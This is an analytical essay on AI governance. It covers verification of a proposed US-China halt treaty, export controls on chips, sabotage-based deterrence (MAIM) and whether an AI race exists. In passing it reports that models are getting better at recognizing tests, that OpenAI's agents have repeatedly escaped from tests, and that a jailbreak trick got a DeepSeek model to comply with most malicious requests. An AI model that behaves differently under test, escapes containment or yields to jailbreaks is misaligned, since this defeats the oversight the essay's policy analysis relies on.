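Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know whether it is running an old model or training a new one. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data, so one of the draft's more practical ideas is for inspectors to fit cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run old models. However, researchers are learning to train models over slower connections.

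Software can also recognise training from a computer's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate, but no one was trying to fool it. Even without cheating, if the software wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 permitted jobs, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

A secure meter inside each chip would give better evidence. It would count operations and report the total in a form that the owner couldn't secretly change. Developers could also save copies of a model during training, so that inspectors could repeat selected stretches and check whether the results match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes both methods as needing more research. Of the 20 measures it examines, the ones a treaty needs most are generally the least ready.

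The study cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when the study appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread enough between late 2031 and early 2034. Scher and colleagues hope for a faster rollout, because they think engineers could add such devices to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

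The meters could be breakable, as long as tampering left marks that inspectors could find later. A government with an advanced laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive. Until meters like these exist, the draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, so immature technology would make the treaty more costly and less certain.

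### Who would notice forbidden research?

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre does, so inspectors would depend more on people. Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best means of finding secret projects. Governments could start using both without new technology. They could also interview researchers and require several employees of each AI company to sign statements that no forbidden work was going on, which would cost little but wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat.

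Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which is a manageable number to watch. Some of them already fear the technology and might report a secret project if they could do so safely. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That might help a researcher who could leave the country, but a government running a secret project would have a strong reason to stop its researchers from leaving.

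AI systems that can do research would make all of these checks less reliable. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI by themselves, so the draft mainly controls training. That assumption now looks doubtful. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes an AI safety project on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. This is only one project, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own models. But if such results hold more widely, people could use permitted models on permitted chips to do forbidden research.

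Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask AI models to do. Many companies already scan requests for signs of weapons work and could also scan for AI research. It would be harder to prove to a foreign government that the scan covered every request. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because a project that has capable AI needs chips but may no longer need many human researchers who could report it.

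### What would happen to a cheat?

The draft's penalties begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against measured protective actions.

Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment in about 2010, and the air strikes on Iran in 2025. Each target was a weaker country without nuclear weapons. These precedents don't show that China or the United States would tolerate a strike on its own data centres because it had signed a treaty.

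The speed of enforcement would also be a problem. An accused country would have five days to explain itself, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The same site would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the Council would have more time to stop a project on the scale of recent frontier models.

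A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. It is hard to imagine the United States doing this after deciding to race again. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but a country would also take a large risk by accepting those.

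### How would the halt begin and end?

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one possible path with six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to attack essential services with AI, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
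3. They test methods of verification and negotiate limits.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it under continuing safeguards.

The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Neither government has publicly accepted the yearly reports or a duty to announce training runs.

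The conditions for ending the halt are vaguer than the limits it imposes. Scher and colleagues suggest that researchers should first build a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

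The Council could relax the rules only by agreement, so either country could keep the halt in place. This would protect the treaty from an impatient government, but it could also make the halt permanent if one side benefited from it and kept finding the evidence inadequate.

### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Governments might find it easier to sign a treaty that took effect only under certain conditions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions Scholefield and colleagues' proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty with mutual verification. Making a treaty conditional could remove two obstacles.

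A treaty can address the fear of being the only one to stop by binding nobody until both rivals have ratified it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that is cautious alone gets 1, but a country that ratifies alone can keep racing and get 2, the same as if it hadn't signed. If both ratify and the treaty works, each gets 3. Ratifying is therefore never worse than staying out, and it may be better. Once both were bound, though, each could still get 4 by cheating successfully, so the treaty would need verification as much as any other. Strict conditions for ratification can also prevent a treaty from taking effect. The nuclear test ban of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it still isn't in force.

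The second obstacle is that governments disagree about the danger. A treaty could borrow the trigger from Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing and require countries to stop only once tests found a specified dangerous ability. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would lose little by signing, since it would expect tests never to find that ability.

Scher and colleagues think waiting is too risky. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a test may find the danger only after the developer has trained the model. Inspectors would then have to control how people use that model as well as what they train. Chips would also spread to more places during the wait. This argument is strong against a plan that postpones all action until a test finds danger, but weaker against one that counts chips and prepares inspections in advance. Even that plan depends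 on good tests, and models are getting better at recognizing tests.

### Preparing without promising to stop

IFP proposes doing the preparation without committing anyone to a halt. Governments and companies would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. A developer that crossed one of these thresholds would have a reason to move people and chips to safety research, protection against AI's dangers, or products based on existing models. IFP thinks progress under such rules could still be much faster than it is now.

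It recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write guidelines for periods of very rapid progress and to prepare verification measures. At home, a partnership between government and industry would build the verification tools. The partnership would give engineers hardware to experiment on and construct a pilot data centre whose use outsiders could verify. It would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching teams that break them.

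The contest is a particularly good idea, because a suspicious government would learn very little from verification tools tested only on honest users. The work would also be cheap. IFP estimates that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, less than OpenAI takes in on an average day. Yet by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification.

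IFP mainly argues that better verification tools would make milder agreements possible. If governments wanted a reliable agreement today, they would probably need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centres down. With good meters, they could forbid only the most dangerous activities. These tools would also help people who want a full halt, since their treaty needs them too.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Like coordinated pausing, it leaves open how great a danger must be before anyone has to slow down. It also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend America's lead. That might give the United States more time and bargaining power, but China may not want to share information about its data centres with a government trying to hold back Chinese industry.

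### Would the benefits be worth giving up?

Some people would die during a long halt because nobody had invented the medicine that would have saved them. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's AI and developing specialised medical systems, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is a far greater risk than governments accept from any other technology.

The disagreement is partly about how many deaths more advanced AI could prevent and how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year halt would result in roughly 120 million additional deaths, or 1.5% of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the halt would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths,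 the reduction would have to exceed 7.5 points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt. So someone can accept that the risk is 10% and still oppose the treaty, if they expect enormous medical benefits or doubt that a halt would reduce the risk by much.

### Could a secret project defeat it?

Several imperfect checks can work well together. If each of four independent checks had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real checks aren't fully independent, because a government that hides a site from satellites will also try to hide it from informants.

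Whether 76% is good enough depends on what the treaty has to achieve. In the assurance game with the payoffs used earlier, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and verification this good could help convince it that the rival will. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so by their standard the treaty must never fail. They concede that a government might one day have to choose between the risks of someone else's secret project and of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence itself.

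### Would governments abuse the monitoring?

A government with the power to question researchers, read their code and control their publications could use it against people who had nothing to do with dangerous AI. Scher acknowledges that such measures could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is small for whistleblower protections and much greater for software that records everything researchers do on their work computers.

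Scher and colleagues reply that continuing the race would be worse for freedom. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, they think perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit the monitoring with narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. For someone who doubts it is coming, the treaty would bring new surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The proposed safeguards are also least convincing in countries where courts and newspapers can't challenge the government, including one of the treaty's two leading members.

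### Would anyone sign it?

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They expect it to appear if world leaders come to understand the danger, and they argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade those leaders.

The behaviour of AI developers suggests that believing AI is dangerous is not enough to make them stop building it. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, yet his company, Anthropic, continues to build frontier models. Scher and colleagues would answer that he is caught in a collective action problem that a treaty could solve, but the leaders of the United States and China would face the same problem when they negotiated the treaty.

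## If rivals cannot be trusted, should a country race, deter or bargain?

The United States and China can't yet verify a halt, and neither trusts the other enough to stop without verification. So each has to decide how to deal with a rival that may be pushing ahead. Some people think a country should take the lead and keep it. Others think it should threaten to disable any project that comes close to dominance. A third group favors bargaining for limits despite the distrust, and a fourth thinks there is no race to win.

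### The case for getting ahead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI leadership as a prize. It claims that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, 2026) and compares the contest to the race to the Moon.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more detailed case, starting from the position that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else. If AI can do that work, repression could spread much further. AI could also bring sudden military advantages. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure through security flaws that no one had yet fixed.

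Anthropic also thinks a comfortable lead is safer than a close race, because companies under pressure test less and governments hesitate to regulate them. This fits the Armstrong model, in which a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

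This is a good argument for preferring a cautious leader to a careless one. But being ahead only gives the leader an opportunity to be cautious, which it might not take. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

### How export controls protect a lead

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

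If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms would take about 2.2 years to make up for an 11-fold disadvantage in computing power. That is slightly longer than the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes American developers can secure. The comparison is rough because the country with fewer chips could concentrate them on one model.

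Chinese developers have several ways around the controls. Smugglers bring in chips, and US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Companies can rent chips abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do in Southeast Asia. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

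On 16 November 2026 the US government acted to restrict the rental of advanced computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

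The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent if those chips are a little over twice as powerful as the H100 or H200.

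At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. So a Chinese company could still rent enough chips for small experiments, but it couldn't train a frontier model in one such data centre fast enough to be useful.

The rule also covers chips already in place, so data centres that were giving Chinese companies more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

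Enforcement will depend on finding out who really owns a data centre's customers. Suppliers must keep records of these checks and treat a data centre's refusal to provide information as a warning sign. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. That would help it with research and serving customers, though it wouldn't give it one large cluster. The rule doesn't address distillation, and it formally cancels a Biden-era rule, never enforced, that would have controlled the export of model weights.

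The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip export policy in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. In May, the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever the subsidiaries are located, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). These shifts may make it hard for developers in China, and for anyone whose plans depend on an American lead, to predict next year's rules.

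Controls can also make bargaining harder. BIS issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted by VOA accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the measures broke understandings between the two countries.

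### Can a country lead and slow down?

Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead, and Amodei wants the industry to pace itself. These positions are compatible if the lead gives developers time to spend on safety. Anthropic says talks with China about AI safety are most promising when America has a large advantage. Amodei's September essay fits this view, since agreement with authoritarian governments is the last of its three steps.

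A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. If the Americans halved their speed and their rivals did not slow down, a six-month lead would last a year and a 24-month lead would last four years.

The plan has a political weakness that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies in an earlier version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wanted America to win a "healthy lead", use part of it to work on alignment, and then set the terms of an international safety regime. China would have to let this happen without attacking and then accept the terms, and the American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead for it. Anthropic's version is less provocative because it asks for one or two years' advantage and does not mention disarming China. But it still relies on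 a government that has so far treated being ahead as a reason not to slow down.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before accepting that rival's permanent dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is a technology executive who now leads AI development at Meta. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would take stronger action only if weaker action failed:

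1. It spies on the rival's AI projects.
2. It secretly sabotages them, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks the data centres physically, perhaps with missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want data centres to be far from cities. Governments could later add inspections, so that a state doesn't attack a harmless project out of ignorance.

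MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM disables a rival's dangerous project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and its victim doesn't need to know who was responsible.

The main attraction of deterrence is that it can start without a treaty or any trust. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that pursuing total dominance is the real aggression and sabotage is self-defence. They also think the threat of sabotage could lead to cooperation, because states would accept inspections to avoid something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a national monopoly on superintelligence, which rivals would try to stop, and a moratorium that nobody could enforce.

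### Would the threat work?

To stop a dangerous project, a state has to discover it in time. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the draft halt treaty, objects that AI systems improving one another could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, this would take months to years. They concede that poor information could lead to premature attacks, but consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence. That is partly fair, but a government that has publicly promised to attack a certain kind of project may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

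They draw the main red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research and development of new AI. A foreign spy might not be able to tell when a company crossed that line, because AI already does some of this work and people could withdraw from the rest gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact, since the United States deters large cyberattacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would trigger retaliation. But a blackout is much easier to notice than a change in who writes the code inside a laboratory.

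The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage works 90% of the time. Trying is then worth 10 on average before costs, so a state would still try if the project cost less than 10. Sabotage could stop most such attempts even if the threat deterred nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would reveal its intentions.

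Those defences create the worst problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Yet developers also need strong security to prevent theft of their models and to contain their agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, have repeatedly escaped from its tests. Some of these security measures would also keep out a foreign government's saboteurs.

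Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computer research, especially while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A government that saw clear signs of runaway progress might take a similar risk.

A later, multi-sovereign version of MAIM would reduce the need for missiles. Most frontier computing power would sit in a few remote sites under an international organisation, and perhaps 30% of the member states could together switch a site off. A state could still attack a site alone as a last resort. This would give smaller countries some power, and no single state could protect a dangerous project with a veto. But the great powers would first have to hand over their best computers, which is more than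 a halt treaty would require, and if they trusted each other enough to do that, they would have less need of deterrence.

### Bargaining without trust

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. They think supporters of racing underestimate the danger, overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect the alternatives. A race makes nuclear conflict more likely and leaves less time for safety research, and the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, so their position partly overlaps with Hendrycks's.

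*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also favours an agreement. Rendall and colleagues list it among the proposals for international restrictions or a moratorium on the most advanced AI.

Bargaining could begin with steps that help a country whatever its rival does. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing them would also show that a country didn't want a race. But a method for making AI obedient might also make it more useful, including to a government that wants to spy on its citizens.

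Larger bargains still need verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that, in the long run, better algorithms could let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement may therefore not last forever, but it could still give researchers time to work on safety.

### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson think the word "race" is misleading. The Moon race ended when someone landed, but military AI competition has no such end point. One country's discoveries also soon help the others. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but its success showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Customers can also switch between models easily, so an early commercial lead may not last.

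Some critics of treating AI as a race accept that an American lead may have value, but want policymakers to weigh it against other costs and benefits, as they do for medicines or power plants. These critics worry most that treating AI as a race makes it less safe, because a race rewards speed over caution. They also warn that talk of a race could create one, if each country takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

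Anthropic partly agrees, and warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". But companies and countries can cut corners even without a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model has no final prize, only profits that depend on who is ahead, and both firms may still race. Arbel and Tokson give good reasons to think that winning is worth less than politicians claim, but the pressure to keep up is still real.

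### How long is the American lead?

| Source | Estimated lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About four months | Best models overall and best open-weight models |
| Scher and colleagues | About six months | American and Chinese AI |
| Anthropic | At least several months | Best American and Chinese models |
| Amodei | Rarely more than six to twelve months | American and Chinese developers |
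| Trump | A year or more | The two countries |

These figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Anthropic says Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private. The lag for open-weight models could therefore make China look further behind than it is. Comparisons of released models can also make China look closer than it is, because American companies hold back some of their best models. Trump's figure deserves the least weight, since a president has reason to overstate his country's lead.

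An estimate of the lag also reflects how fast a follower can copy, which may be very different from how fast it could advance alone. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they would slow down when the Americans did, and America would lose less of its lead by pacing than the simple arithmetic suggests. If they mainly need to know that an idea works, as with o1, they could soon carry on without help. The evidence supports a lead of months more than a lead of years, but doesn't show how much of that lead would remain after a slowdown.

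### Would coming first bring lasting dominance?

Those who expect the leading country to gain lasting dominance do so mainly because AI could speed up its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Altman's idea of doing ten years' research in one. At that pace, a country six months behind would trail by what used to be five years of progress. In that time, the leader might invent weapons that its rival couldn't resist, or make its rival's nuclear weapons useless.

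But the follower could start the same process six months later. If returns diminish, as Arbel and Tokson expect, it would eventually catch up. They think a country could win permanently only by using its temporary advantage to conquer or disable its rival. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. They also cite others who expect spies to copy any breakthrough.

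Historical evidence supports both sides. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and didn't give it control of the world. But Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these require factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. AI models are easier to copy than factories, so a lead in AI may last longer if it depends on chips than on ideas.

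Nobody has seen fully automated AI research, so this evidence can't settle the question, but it makes racing hard to defend as a safe choice. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to interfere if coming first would bring dominance. If it wouldn't, the benefit is too small to justify a large risk of catastrophe.

### Does China want restraint?

Xi's call in Shenzhen for coordination and human control, which Global Times reported, suggests that China wants some restraint. Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they haven't seen the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

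Anthropic emphasises China's actions. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its army uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that China wants powerful AI and will use it for military purposes, but weaker evidence that it is rushing to build superintelligence, which is a much more specific aim.

The chip shortage makes China's intentions hard to read. A country that couldn't get enough chips to race would look much like one that had chosen not to. Its leaders would also have reason to favour limits that slowed the United States more than their own country. Xi's words are therefore encouraging but weak evidence of what China intends. China could offer better evidence by announcing its large training runs in advance, or by accepting a limit that it had enough chips to exceed. The United States could test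 China's intentions by offering to do the same.

### Is losing worse than an accident?

Some people would rather risk a catastrophe than let a rival win. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. If several countries reasoned this way, the combined risk could become very large.

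The choice depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a country's own safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Racing brings a 20% chance of disaster and, if there is none, a 70% chance of winning. Pacing brings a 10% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of winning otherwise. If a rival's safe victory is worth *v*, racing is the better choice when

0.56 + 0.24*v* > 0.45 + 0.45*v*,

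which means *v* must be below about 0.52. With these invented numbers, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction should race, and someone who thinks it would be three-quarters as good as an American one should not.

Evidence can improve the estimates of risk, but *v* is partly a moral judgement. Anthropic's warning about automated repression is a serious reason to set *v* low, especially if a government that used such repression could never be overthrown. But people can survive a dictatorship and might one day escape it, whereas extinction is permanent. An American victory could also bring tyranny if it gave a small group control of a superintelligence.

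How much a country loses by coming second also depends on how quickly knowledge spreads. If it spreads as quickly as Arbel and Tokson believe, the second country may get similar AI a few months later. That would be a much smaller loss than permanent domination, and avoiding it would be a poor reason to accept a one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI.
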